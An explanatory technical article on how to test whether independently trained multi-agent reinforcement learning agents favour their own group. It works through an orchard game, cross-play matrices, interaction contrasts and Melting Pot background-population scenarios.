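# Testing whether trained agents favour their own group: cross-play, background populations and identity-marker swaps

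## What counts as in-group favouritism in a trained agent

In-group favouritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders because of their membership. Psychologists have documented it in people for decades. Even when experimenters sort strangers into groups at random and tell them so, participants divide money in favour of their own group, as Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) recount in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*. Computer programs that learn by trial and error can do something similar. When several learn in the same simulated world, each adapts to the others' habits, and the trained programs may leave one another alone but harass newcomers, even though nobody rewarded them for treating newcomers differently. Several more mundane causes can produce the same pattern, so the term needs a fairly strict definition before anyone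 tries to measure it.

### Learning agents and a shared orchard

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, often a small image of its surroundings, and picks an action. Some actions bring a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions from observations. In recent work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one play of the game from a fresh start to the end, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over that episode. A training run is the whole process from random networks to finished policies. When there are several agents in the world, each must also learn about its co-players (the other agents in the same episode), which keep changing because they are learning too.

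The running example is a game from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, in which agents share an orchard and earn reward only by collecting apples. The chance that a picked apple regrows depends on how many other apples are within two squares of it: 10% per step with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A picked apple takes ten steps on average to return in a full patch and a hundred in a nearly bare one, and a patch that the agents strip completely stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. Each agent also has a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change any agent's reward, but the target loses time it could have spent picking apples, and the shooter loses a little time aiming.

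*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), by Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, is a collection of more than 50 such games with test scenarios for each. Its version keeps the same design, but apples regrow more slowly. The chance of regrowth per step is 2.5% with three or more neighbouring apples, 0.5% with two and 0.1% with one.

Suppose two separate training runs, A and B, each produce eight agents for the original orchard. Both runs give a reward of one point per apple. Agents from run A appear red to the others, and agents from run B appear blue. After training, an experimenter freezes all sixteen policies so they stop learning, then puts four agents from each run into one orchard. The red agents fire at blue agents more than at red ones. This result alone is not enough to show favouritism.

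### Three things "group" can mean

The red agents learned together and share a colour, and they may also share habits by which they can recognise one another. Each of these defines a different kind of group, and the groups no longer have the same members once someone changes the setup.

Agents that learned together in one run form a training group. Agapiou and colleagues warn that agents can become overfit to one another's behaviour, meaning that they perform well with the partners they trained with and badly with anyone else. This can happen even when an agent cannot tell its training partners from other agents.

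In a second sense, a group is a set of agents that share an identity marker, an observable feature such as a colour or a label. Agents can learn to base their behaviour on an initially meaningless marker. In *The emergence of segregation* (2020), simple reinforcement learners playing coordination games in pairs came to base their actions on an arbitrary two-valued marker; without markers, the whole population settled on a single norm. Köster and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning agents preferred partners of their own colour in a game where colour did not affect reward.

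Agents can also recognise their own kind by behaviour alone. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, studied strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They used evolutionary algorithms to train strategies for a population in which copies of successful players gradually replace the others. Some of these strategies evolved "handshakes", opening sequences of moves by which a strategy can detect a copy of itself, and the strategies best at resisting invaders relied on them.

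A test for favouritism towards one kind of group can miss favouritism towards another. In the original orchard of Perolat and colleagues, every agent sees itself as blue and all others as red, so agents can't tell from colour which run a co-player came from. Swapping colours there would change nothing, yet agents from one run could still spare each other because they recognise some habit of movement. Conversely, each run might contain four red and four blue agents that all favour their own colour regardless of run. An experimenter who compares pairings within a run (A–A) with pairings across runs (A–B), with the colours balanced in both, will then find no difference and may wrongly report that the agents are impartial.

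### The definition, and why earnings are not enough

An agent shows in-group favouritism if it treats a co-player better because that co-player belongs to its own group. For this to be true, the agent's behaviour toward the co-player would have to change if the experimenter changed the co-player's group membership but kept its position, skill and past conduct the same.

Treatment means what the agent does to the co-player. In the orchard, it can fire or hold fire, and it can strip a patch or leave apples for whoever comes next. In an invented example, red agents fire in 6% of encounters with other red agents and 18% of encounters with blue agents. This difference of 12 percentage points is evidence of favouritism only to the extent that the encounters were otherwise alike. Blue agents may wander closer to the good patches, and red agents that fire at any intruder would then produce the same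 rates.

Outcome means what each side earns. It is much easier to record than treatment because the game already computes it. *Melting Pot 2.0* uses outcomes for both its main score, the mean return of the agents under test, and a proposed secondary score, the mean return of the other agents. Outcome is only loosely linked to treatment, and agents can earn well even when they treat each other with hostility. A hit removes its target for 25 steps, or 2.5% of an episode, so a blue agent that takes eight hits loses a fifth of its time, but how many apples it loses depends on the state of the orchard. Perolat and colleagues found that their agents first overharvested ruinously, then learned to shoot one another more and more often. As the shooting spread, average returns recovered and ended slightly above their earlier peak, because agents in time-out were not picking and the patches could regrow.

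Agents' earnings can also diverge when there are no groups. In one of their experiments, only one of twelve agents had the beam, and it learned to defend a small territory and earned more than the other eleven. When all twelve had the beam on maps with walled regions, inequality rose as the regions became easier to defend, and the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the reward for a long time. This exclusion isn't favouritism, because the agent doing it kept everyone else out.

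Two agents can work together to keep outsiders away without favouring each other as group members. In one version of the orchard in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the apple room has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents. Each guard benefits from a competent partner at the other door, whoever that partner is. In one scenario, the second guard is a stranger to the tested agent, which never met it in training. If the tested agent cooperates with the stranger as readily as with a partner from its own training run, it is excluding outsiders without favouring the agents it trained with. It may be showing favouritism if it shoots the stranger but spares the training partner, provided that both behaved alike.

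### What can pass for favouritism

Unequal skill is the most obvious thing that can be mistaken for favouritism. If run A happened to make the red agents faster pickers and better shots, blue agents will do badly in a mixed orchard even when red agents fire at both colours equally.

Mismatched conventions can also look like favouritism, even when the agents are equally skilled. A convention is an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if the partner shares it. If red agents always circle a patch clockwise and blue agents always circle it anticlockwise, agents in mixed groups will get in each other's way and score lower, even though no agent prefers either group.

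An agent may also show statistical discrimination, using a visible feature as a stand-in for a partner's quality because the two went together in training. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with taste-based discrimination, an intrinsic preference for one group over another. The practical difference is that the learned association can favour the agent's own group or another. For example, a red agent whose restrained, reliable co-players in training were mostly blue would come to prefer blue partners.

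An agent may recognise particular individuals rather than a group. In *First Steps Toward a Swarm Robotics Model of Self-Domestication*, robots that remembered past dealings with each partner developed what the paper calls a classic "in-group bias". Unlike this familiarity, group favouritism would extend to a member of the same group whom the robot had never met. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues separated group identity from individual identity by giving each agent a colour, which it shared with others, and a badge that was unique within the episode.

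Reciprocity means treating others as they have treated you. A red agent that shoots only those who have shot at it will shoot mostly blue agents if blue agents shoot more often than red ones. The case is harder when the agent responds to what *other* members of a group did. Language-model agents seem to do something like this, since *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that their favouritism tracks what they have watched the group do and that individual reputation overrides it.

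### How favouritism can arise without reward

Reciprocating towards the wrong individual is enough to create favouritism where there was none. Montrey and Shultz (2019) showed this in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, using a simulation of 1,000 agents, each linked to ten random neighbours and randomly assigned one of two tags. Neighbours play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. The tags don't affect payoffs, and the simulation has no selection that could produce a preference for a tag.

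Each agent keeps two estimates about a partner: *p*, the chance that the partner cooperates when the agent cooperates, and *q*, the chance that the partner cooperates when the agent defects. Both start at one half. The agent calculates *p* as (times both cooperated + 1) / (times the agent cooperated + 2), and *q* in the same way from the times it defected. It cooperates if its expected payoff from cooperating, 3*p* − 1, is greater than its expected payoff from defecting, 3*q*.

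At the start, each agent expects a payoff of 0.5 from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting, so all of them defect. Each mutual defection lowers *q*. After four, *q* is 1/6 and the expected payoffs are equal. After the fifth, *q* is 1/7, the expected payoff from defecting is only about 0.43, and the agent tries cooperating. Two neighbours that have only defected against each other reach this point together, barring slips. They cooperate in the same round, *p* rises to 2/3, and they keep cooperating. In the version where agents track each neighbour separately, cooperation rises to about 84% with same-tag and other-tag partners alike.

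Montrey and Shultz then changed only how agents tracked outsiders. Agents still tracked insiders one by one but kept a single *p* and a single *q* for all outsiders, as if these were one individual. This resembles what psychologists call outgroup homogeneity bias, in which people find members of another group harder to tell apart than members of their own. The five discouraging defections can now come from five different outsiders, so agents try cooperating with the other group *sooner*, and cooperation between the groups spikes early in the simulation. The spike doesn't last, because the outsider at the other end keeps its own pooled count and may not be ready to cooperate. If it defects, *p* drops to 1/3, and the agent no longer expects to gain from cooperating, so it stops cooperating with every outsider it knows. Its other outsider neighbours experience this as an unprovoked defection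 and lower their estimates for the agent's whole group. Cooperation between the groups collapses as retaliation spreads, while cooperation within them survives.

Montrey and Shultz count a higher rate of cooperation toward insiders as favouritism. Their result also meets the stricter definition, because agents defect against an outsider with a spotless record over someone else's conduct but don't do this to an insider with the same record. No agent in the model likes its own group or gains from treating the two groups differently.

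The size of the effect depends on how many of an agent's partners are blamed for what one of them does. More groups reduce favouritism, because if each of an agent's neighbours belongs to a different group, tracking groups is the same as tracking individuals. A higher payoff from cooperation also reduces it. Having fewer neighbours reduces it when there are twenty groups, but with only two groups favouritism stays high even at three neighbours each. Stewart and Raihani (2022), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, found a compatible result in a model where strategies spread by imitation and respond to a group's average behaviour. In that model, the robustness of cooperation falls roughly with the square of the number of group members a player deals with. When the benefit of help is twenty times its cost, players remain more likely than not to cooperate with groups of up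 to about 50. When the benefit is five times the cost, the limit is about 10.

It is less certain how far this carries over to trained neural networks. Montrey and Shultz built the pooling in by hand, whereas a network would have to learn it, perhaps because it sees too little of the outsiders to learn to tell them apart. Köster and colleagues offer some support, since their agents' colour bias grew when a bad partner from the other group was hard to single out. The mechanism also requires the groups to have met. It could turn red agents against blue ones within a single training run, but agents from runs A and B have no shared history to retaliate for. If they treat each other badly when they first meet, the cause must be unfamiliar appearance or habits, or one of the look-alikes.

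## Building and reading a cross-play matrix

Agents from runs A and B have never played together, so the experimenter has to pair them to see how they treat each other. A cross-play matrix is a table of the results when agents from each run play with agents from every run, including their own. Researchers developed it to measure how well agents cooperate with partners they did not train with. It can also serve as a first test of whether agents favour their own training group, provided that the experimenter allows for unequal skill and clashing conventions.

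### The procedure

In a two-player version of the orchard, the experimenter trains several runs separately, using the same code but a different random seed for each. The seed determines the starting network and the chance events of training. The experimenter then freezes the policies and pairs every run with itself and every other run for many episodes.

Each pair should play in both seating orders, because one seat may start closer to the apples. Random seating also works. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) note in *ConventionPlay* that it turns an asymmetric two-player game into a symmetric one, as long as each policy can tell which role it has.

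For each episode, the experimenter records each side's return separately, along with how often each agent fired at the other and how often it had the other in range and could have fired. A single number per pairing is enough for studying cooperation but not favouritism. Many published matrices hold only that one number, because both players receive the same reward in the games they use.

The returns go into a table with a row and a column for each run. Cell AB holds the average return of an agent from run A when its partner comes from run B, and BA holds the average return of the agent from B in those same episodes. The diagonal cells, AA and BB, hold the returns of partners that trained together. In many studies a single network plays both seats during training, so a diagonal cell pairs an agent with a copy of itself. Researchers studying groups would do better to train at least two separate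 policies in each run and pair those.

An agent's self-play score is its return with the partners it trained with, and its cross-play score is its return with partners from a different run. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula for two players who share a reward. Let J(x, y) be the expected return with policy x in seat one and policy y in seat two, and let A₁ be the policy that run A trained for seat one. The cross-play score of runs A and B is then

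XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

With S runs, the average self-play score is the mean of the S diagonal cells, and the average cross-play score is the mean of the S(S − 1) off-diagonal cells. The self-play to cross-play gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. If the gap is small, the agents coordinate about as well with agents from other runs as with their training partners.

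### Origins in zero-shot coordination

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced cross-play as an easy way to predict whether agents could cooperate with people. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without having practised together or agreed on how to play.

A simple game illustrates the difficulty. Two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on a lever and score 1 every time. Agents from separate runs usually settle on different levers, and on average only one pair in ten matches. Now suppose that matching on one particular lever earns only 0.9. Two strangers who both look for the lever that stands out can choose that one and earn 0.9, while guessing among the other nine earns about 0.11 on average. Agents trained in ordinary self-play never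 choose it, because they can earn 1 by matching on any other lever.

Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, pairs agents with partners that see a randomly relabelled version of the game. Conventions that depend on arbitrary labels fail in training, so the agents learn strategies that work without them. The main experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The researchers relabelled the game by shuffling the colours of the cards.

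The experiment compared four training methods, each used to train twelve models (three seeds for each of four network designs). Every pair of models trained with the same method played 10,000 games. Agents trained with the baseline method, SAD, averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs. Adding Other-Play raised this cross-play score to 15.32, and also training agents to predict whether a card is playable raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores barely changed. The baseline agents had learned private codes. For example, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

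Hanabi players share a single score, so an agent that played badly with a stranger would lose as many points as the stranger did. Even a gap of more than 21 points out of 25 between self-play and cross-play therefore does not by itself show favouritism.

### Allowing for weak partners

The table below gives three invented matrices. Each shows the row agent's return.

| | AA | AB | BA | BB | A's own gap (AA − AB) | Interaction contrast |
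|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is the weaker partner | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Same-run pairs do better | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Conventions clash | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

In the top row, A earns 3 points less with B than with its own kind. So does B, which earns 7 with A and only 4 with another B. Everybody loses 3 points by playing with B, and the likeliest reason is that B is bad at the game. The interaction contrast corrects for this by taking the average within-group score and subtracting the average between-group score:

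(AA + BB − AB − BA) / 2.

It is (10 + 4 − 7 − 7) / 2 = 0 in the first matrix and (10 + 8 − 6 − 8) / 2 = 2 in the second.

To see why the correction works, suppose that each return is a sum of separate effects. There is a general level *m*, a row effect *r* for how well an agent does with anyone, a column effect *c* for how much a partner adds to anyone's return, and a same-group effect *g* that appears only when both agents come from the same run. Leaving out chance variation, the cells are

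AA = m + r_A + c_A + g
AB = m + r_A + c_B
BA = m + r_B + c_A
BB = m + r_B + c_B + g.

Adding AA and BB and subtracting AB and BA leaves 2*g*, because each row and column effect is added once and subtracted once.

The cancellation works only if each cell counts equally and each run appears equally often as row and as column. If the experimenter runs 30 episodes of AA and 10 of BB in the first example, then averages over episodes instead of cells, the within-group average becomes (30 × 10 + 10 × 4) / 40 = 8.5. The between-group average stays at 7, which creates a false same-group advantage of 1.5. In a complete matrix with more than two runs, the gap between average self-play and average cross-play meets these conditions and equals *g*, but a single run's gap does not. An experimenter can drop a bad model and keep the matrix balanced by deleting both its row and its column. Hu and colleagues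 also report scores with the worst model removed from each grid, which raised the cross-play score for SAD with Other-Play from 15.32 to 18.28.

Two runs are not enough to show which group is responsible for a positive contrast. Column A shows what A's partners earn, which reflects how A treats them. In the second matrix, A's partner earns 10 if it is another A and 8 if it is a B. B's partner earns 8 if it is another B and 6 if it is an A. If A and B are equally good at earning, each group gives its own members 2 points more. But if A is better at earning by 2 points, then A treats everyone alike and B gives its own members 4 points more, because B's partner earns 2 points more if it is a B, when equal treatment would have earned it 2 points less. A third run, C, can distinguish between these cases. If A and B earn the same when paired with C, both groups favour their own members equally.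 If A earns 2 points more with C than B does, only B favours its own members. This assumes that C treats A and B alike.

The model also assumes that skills add up, and in some games they don't. If the return is the product of the two players' skills, with A at 4 and B at 2, the cells are 16, 8, 8 and 4, and the contrast is 2 even though group membership plays no part in the game. When skills multiply, the contrast equals half the square of the difference in skill, so it is positive whenever two runs differ in skill. If one competent player is enough, so that the return instead equals the better player's skill, the cells are 4, 4, 4 and 2, and the contrast is −1. It is therefore safer to compare runs of similar skill. If the runs are unequal, the experimenter can check whether the contrast grows with the difference in skill, as it would if skill were producing it.

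### Convention mismatch

In the third matrix of the table, each run earns 10 with itself and 2 with the other, so neither is weaker and the contrast is 8. Conventions alone can produce such a contrast. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two chess players who greet each other with either a handshake or a fist bump, gaining a point if they match and losing one if they don't. A run that always shakes hands scores 1 with itself, as does a run that always bumps fists, and each scores −1 with the other. The contrast is 2, even though neither run is deliberately disfavouring the other.

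Conventions may conflict only in part. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a signalling game of 16 rounds in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters to Bob. The pair gains a point if Bob guesses the number, loses one if he guesses wrong, and scores zero if he declines to guess. One pair might learn to send A, B, C and D for the four numbers in order, while another swaps B and C. If the numbers are equally likely and each Bob keeps to his own code, each original pair scores 16. In a mixed pair, Bob guesses right half the time and wrong half the time, so the score averages zero.

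In Hanabi, differences in how partners play appear to account for most of the variation in cross-play scores. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten models with each of three methods and played all 900 pairings for 10,000 games each. They also measured how often a test partner would choose the same action as the agent's training partner in the same situation. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with a correlation between 0.874 and 0.905 depending on the method. The correlation alone doesn't rule out favouritism, since an agent that recognised its own kind by behaviour and treated it better would show the same pattern. But the agent would gain nothing from favouritism in a game with one shared score, and differences in play explain the result without it.

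The exception is agents rewarded in training for scoring badly with outsiders. They can learn to recognise an outsider by its opening moves, and *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) proposes a training method to prevent this.

### Telling mismatch from favouritism

If agents treat strangers worse, clashing conventions are a less likely reason in a game that needs no convention, or one in which every run arrives at the same convention. A contest over a single resource fits this description best, and driving seems to fit it better than Hanabi does. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports results for all 25 pairings of five independently trained driving agents. Their success rate and realism with agents from other runs closely matched those with agents from their own run.

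An experimenter can check for hidden conventions by training a control set of agents in the same game with a shared reward. If these agents score as well in cross-play as they do with their training partners, differences in habits probably don't lower scores in this game. The check is imperfect, because agents with separate rewards may develop conventions that agents with a shared reward don't need, such as rules about who gives way.

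Agents that are all willing to cooperate can still fail to do so if they follow different rules about sharing. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied bargaining problems, where several outcomes are good for both players but each player prefers a different one. In their simplest game, the players earn 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they differ. A reasonable principle supports each choice, since Bach gives the higher total and Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player. Stastny and colleagues found that standard algorithms for learning cooperation fail in such games when independently trained agents follow different principles. They argue that this problem doesn't arise in simpler games like the prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation.

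Their game shows how this kind of disagreement appears in a matrix. If run A always plays Bach and its two agents take turns in each seat, AA is 2.5. If run B always plays Stravinsky, BB is 2. AB and BA are both zero, so the contrast is 2.25. Recording the two sides' payoffs separately helps because it shows that both get nothing in mixed pairs and neither gains at the other's expense.

Two matrices with the same contrast can differ in who loses in mixed pairs. Suppose A and B each earn 10 at home. In one matrix, both earn 8 in mixed pairs. In the other, A earns 12 and B earns 4. The contrast is 2 in both. Equal losses suggest that the agents are getting in each other's way, but they don't rule out hostility to outsiders, since an agent may give up some of its own apples to chase an outsider away. The lopsided case looks more like exploitation, though a run that is greedy with everyone would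 produce the same split.

Counts of harmful acts come closest to measuring treatment, and the same contrast works for them. In the earlier invented example, red agents fire in 6% of encounters with red and 18% with blue. If blue agents fire at red in 8% of encounters and at blue in 20%, both groups fire at blue 12 points more often. The between-group average is (18 + 8) / 2 = 13% and the within-group average is (6 + 20) / 2 = 13%, so the contrast is zero. If blue agents instead fired at red in 18% of encounters and at blue in 6%, the between-group rate would exceed the within-group rate by 12 points. The red agents' figures are the same in both cases, so the experimenter needs the whole matrix to distinguish them.

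Acts that require an agent to give something up are more informative about group bias than acts that earn it reward. An agent that picks an apple near a stranger may just be after the apple, but shooting the stranger takes time. If agents have learned different conventions about which way to circle a patch, they should collide and waste steps, but there is no obvious reason for them to shoot more.

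Even so, a difference in shots doesn't prove that agents favour their own group. Ni and colleagues point out that deep networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those they trained on. A stranger's habits can lead an agent into situations it never met in training, where it may fire for reasons unrelated to the stranger's group. An agent may also be firing back after the other happened to shoot first. It helps to count only shots fired before the other side has fired, and to compare encounters at the same distance and with the same number of apples nearby. Any difference that remains is a reason to run the more controlled tests.

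### Different seeds and different implementations

So far the runs have differed only in random seed. Two laboratories that build agents independently will also make different choices in their code, and agents might work better with partners built from the same code. If so, a matrix that varies only the seed would miss these wider groups.

Wolski and colleagues tested this for Other-Play in the Yokai Learning Environment, a cooperative game that its creators proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They wrote 22 implementations, varying details such as network type, number of layers, learning-rate schedule and weight initialisation, and trained eight seeds of each, 176 policies in all. They discarded the eleven implementations that failed to reach a self-play score of 5, so that incompetent agents wouldn't distort the comparison. For the remaining eleven, they compared cross-play between different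 seeds of the same implementation with cross-play between different implementations.

Pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). None of the paired agents had played together before, so the comparison isolates the effect of sharing code, which was negligible. An effect of a few per cent could have gone undetected, because the first interval extends about 0.28 either side of its average.

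This is useful for testing favouritism because it suggests that new seeds can stand in for agents from other developers. That saves a lot of work, given that training one seed took up to nine hours on a graphics processor. It is less clear how far the result extends, because Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method. The method matters especially because Other-Play is designed to remove arbitrary conventions, while ordinary self-play leaves many more that differences in code could affect.

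In Hu and colleagues' older cross-play grids for Hanabi, SAD agents trained with Other-Play cooperated almost perfectly with one another when all had the simplest network design, but their cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated. An experimenter who trained only the simplest design would have concluded that agents cooperate very well with partners they had not trained with. Varying the network design in at least a few runs is therefore worthwhile, particularly for agents trained by ordinary self-play.

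### Similarity scores and clusters

With many runs, it becomes useful to ask which of them are compatible. Ni and colleagues score each pair of runs by dividing cross-play by self-play:

s(A, B) = (AB + BA) / (AA + BB).

For the three matrices in the table, *s* is 14/14 = 1, 14/18 = 0.78 and 4/20 = 0.2. When the self-play scores sum to more than zero, *s* equals 1 exactly when the interaction contrast is 0, and it is below 1 when the contrast is positive. The score can be compared between games with different reward scales, but it depends on where the zero of the reward lies. Adding 10 to every return in the second matrix raises *s* from 0.78 to 0.89, while the contrast stays at 2. With negative returns, *s* can become meaningless.

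The next step is to sort the runs into clusters. Ni and colleagues use spectral clustering, which treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network and looks for clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them. Their version sets the number of clusters automatically. They tested it on agents for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They had trained each agent with slightly different random bonuses so that the agents would develop different strategies. In a layout called Large Room, the method found three clusters. Agents in the same cluster tended to work well together even though they came from separate runs.

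Sriraman and colleagues cluster the runs in two other ways. The first groups runs with similar rows, meaning runs that earn similar returns with the same partners. The second approximates the matrix *X* as a product, *X* ≈ *ZWZ*ᵀ. Each row of *Z* gives how strongly a policy belongs to each convention, from 0 to 1, and *W* gives the return when two followers of the same convention meet. The experimenter must choose the number of conventions for both methods. The second method also assumes that any two followers of one convention are compatible, which fails if the players must take different roles and have no signal for deciding who takes which.

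Clusters don't reliably separate favouritism from mismatched conventions, because they are based on returns. An experimenter could compare partners from the same run with partners from other runs in the same cluster, on the assumption that both share a convention, and attribute any remaining difference to favouritism. But if agents from run A treat agents from run B badly, the returns fall and the method places A and B in different clusters, so the comparison excludes some of the cases the experimenter is looking for. A block of high scores could likewise reflect a shared convention or runs whose agents treat one another well. Sriraman and colleagues name the reliance on returns as a main limitation of their method and suggest adding information about behaviour.

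A sounder design uses separate evidence to cluster the runs and to compare them. The experimenter clusters runs by how their agents move and pick when alone in the orchard, where they have nobody to favour, then compares shots per encounter within each cluster. The clustering may miss conventions that appear only around other agents, but it no longer depends on the effect under study.

### One-sided cross-play

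A matrix made from a single training method can also miss assumptions that all its agents share but outsiders lack. Lucas and Allen (2022) proposed one-sided cross-play, which pairs the agents under test with partners from methods that aren't specifically designed for cooperating with strangers. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, used it in two-player Hanabi with 40 such partners, trained by four kinds of self-play.

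Off-Belief Learning is a method that discourages agents from giving moves arbitrary meanings. Its agents averaged 23.80 out of a possible 25 with agents from other seeds of the same method, but 3.80 with the 40 outsiders. An ordinary matrix would have shown almost no gap between seeds, and a reader could have concluded that these agents play well with anyone. Agents from plain self-play did better with the outsiders (7.68) than with other seeds of their own method (3.96). Hui and colleagues' own method scored 20.77 across seeds and 15.95 with the outsiders.

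The Off-Belief agents thus cooperate well with agents trained in the same way, even if they didn't train together, but less well with outsiders. As before, favouritism is an unlikely explanation because the players share a score. More likely, the method leads every run to the same reading of the hints, which the outsiders don't share. A flat matrix of seeds from one method therefore can't establish that agents are impartial towards everyone.

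A low one-sided score doesn't prove bias either. The test measures how the agents under test do with outsiders but not how the outsiders do with their own training partners, and the interaction contrast needs both. Without both, the test can't separate a same-group effect from a column effect. Column effects were large in Hui and colleagues' partner-by-partner scores, where a few partners were easy for the agents of all three methods they compared and a few others were hard for all of them.

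Yu and colleagues' results show how misleading this can be. Agents trained with a method called VDN scored 7.70 with other VDN agents and 9.97 with agents from two other methods, which looks like a preference for outsiders. Agents from the other two methods scored one to three points higher with their own kind. VDN agents may simply be harder for any agent to play with, including other VDN agents. To find out, an experimenter would complete the table by having the outsiders play among themselves, then calculate the contrast between methods in the same way as between runs.

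Hui and colleagues concede that their choice of outsiders may bias the scores, because partners of this kind can't represent every possible stranger. They therefore report both kinds of cross-play.

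## Placing agents among an unfamiliar background population

A cross-play matrix usually compares agents two at a time, but some favouritism may only appear in larger groups. For example, one red agent may ignore a blue agent that five red agents would drive out of the orchard. To test for this, an experimenter can put several agents from one run in the same game and fill the remaining places with agents they have never met. The Melting Pot benchmark already does this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark, and Agapiou and colleagues later expanded it. Its standard score measures how well the tested agents do among strangers, so it can rise when they treat the strangers worse. These trials can also test for favouritism if the experimenter records how the strangers do and adds the right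 comparisons.

### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot calls the physical part of a game (the map, objects and rules) the substrate. The agents under test are the focal agents. A background population of agents that the focal agents never meet in training fills the remaining player slots. Each test scenario combines a substrate with a particular background population.

The researcher trains the focal agents in the substrate, by any method and for any length of time, and then freezes them. For each test episode, the benchmark draws agents at random from the trained set to fill the focal places and from the background population to fill the rest. It then averages the returns of the focal agents only. These agents already know the substrate, so a poor result suggests that they have trouble with unfamiliar agents.

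In symbols, a scenario for a substrate M with *n* places consists of M, a list c = (c₁, …, cₙ) and a background population *g*. Each cᵢ is 1 if a focal agent takes place *i* and 0 if a background agent does. If *f* is the focal population, the policy in place *i* comes from *f* when cᵢ = 1 and from *g* when cᵢ = 0. Both *f* and *g* are probability distributions over policies, so different agents can turn up in each episode. With *k* focal places, the main score, called the focal per-capita return, is

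R_focal = (1/*k*) Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ].

Here Rᵢ is the return of the agent in place *i*, the sum runs over all *n* places, and E averages over the draws of agents and the chance events in the game. Agapiou and colleagues add a role for each place, such as predator or prey, and both populations supply agents suited to the role. Whoever trains the focal agents knows the substrate but not the roles, the number of focal places or the background population.

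A scenario is in resident mode if focal agents outnumber background agents, and in visitor mode if background agents outnumber them. The 2021 version also had scenarios with equal numbers of each, and a "universalization" mode in which copies of one focal agent filled every place.

Published charts usually rescale scores so that the worst agent's return is 0 and the best agent's is 1. The worst agent often acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. Raw returns are more useful for studying favouritism because the rescaling differs between scenarios.

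### How favouritism can raise the score

Suppose five red focal agents from run A share an orchard with two blue agents from run B. For comparison, the experimenter replaces the red agents with five from a third run, C, that are about as skilled as the blue agents and as unfamiliar to them as the red agents are. The returns in this example are invented.

| Five focal places | Two background places | Average return of the five | Average return of the two |
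|---|---|---|---|
| Run C | Run B | 15 | 14 |
| Run A | Run B | 19 | 8 |

The focal return rises from 15 to 19, so the benchmark records an improvement, even though the two blue agents each lose 6 of their 14 points. Total reward wouldn't reveal the problem either. It rises from 103 to 111, because the five focal agents gain 20 points between them and the two blue agents lose 12.

Some of the benchmark's scenarios reward this kind of outcome by design. Agapiou and colleagues include two seven-player orchard scenarios in which five focal agents are joined by two background agents that overharvest. They describe the solution as harvesting sustainably and zapping the background agents (hitting them with the time-out beam) whenever they come too close to a patch. The focal agents might do the same to a training partner that stripped patches, so this needn't be favouritism. But in one scenario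 in the orchard with two entrances, the two visitors harvest sustainably, and Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal agents still do better by keeping them out. They also acknowledge that the main score doesn't measure how rewards are distributed, so it wouldn't reward agents for taking turns in the apple room instead.

A scenario from the 2021 version comes close to rewarding favouritism. Eight players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, then meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the cooperator scores 0. Six of the players are focal agents, and the other two are background agents that cooperate with everyone. Leibo and colleagues write that the focal agents should defect against the background agents but identify them carefully, because defecting against one another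 would lower the focal agents' score.

If every pair meets equally often, focal agents that cooperate with everyone earn 3 per meeting. Those that defect against everyone earn (5 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 7 = 1.86. Those that cooperate with each other and defect against the newcomers earn the most, (5 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 7 = 3.29. Compared with cooperating with everyone, this raises each focal agent's earnings by 0.29 per meeting and lowers each newcomer's by 2.57, from 3 to 0.43.

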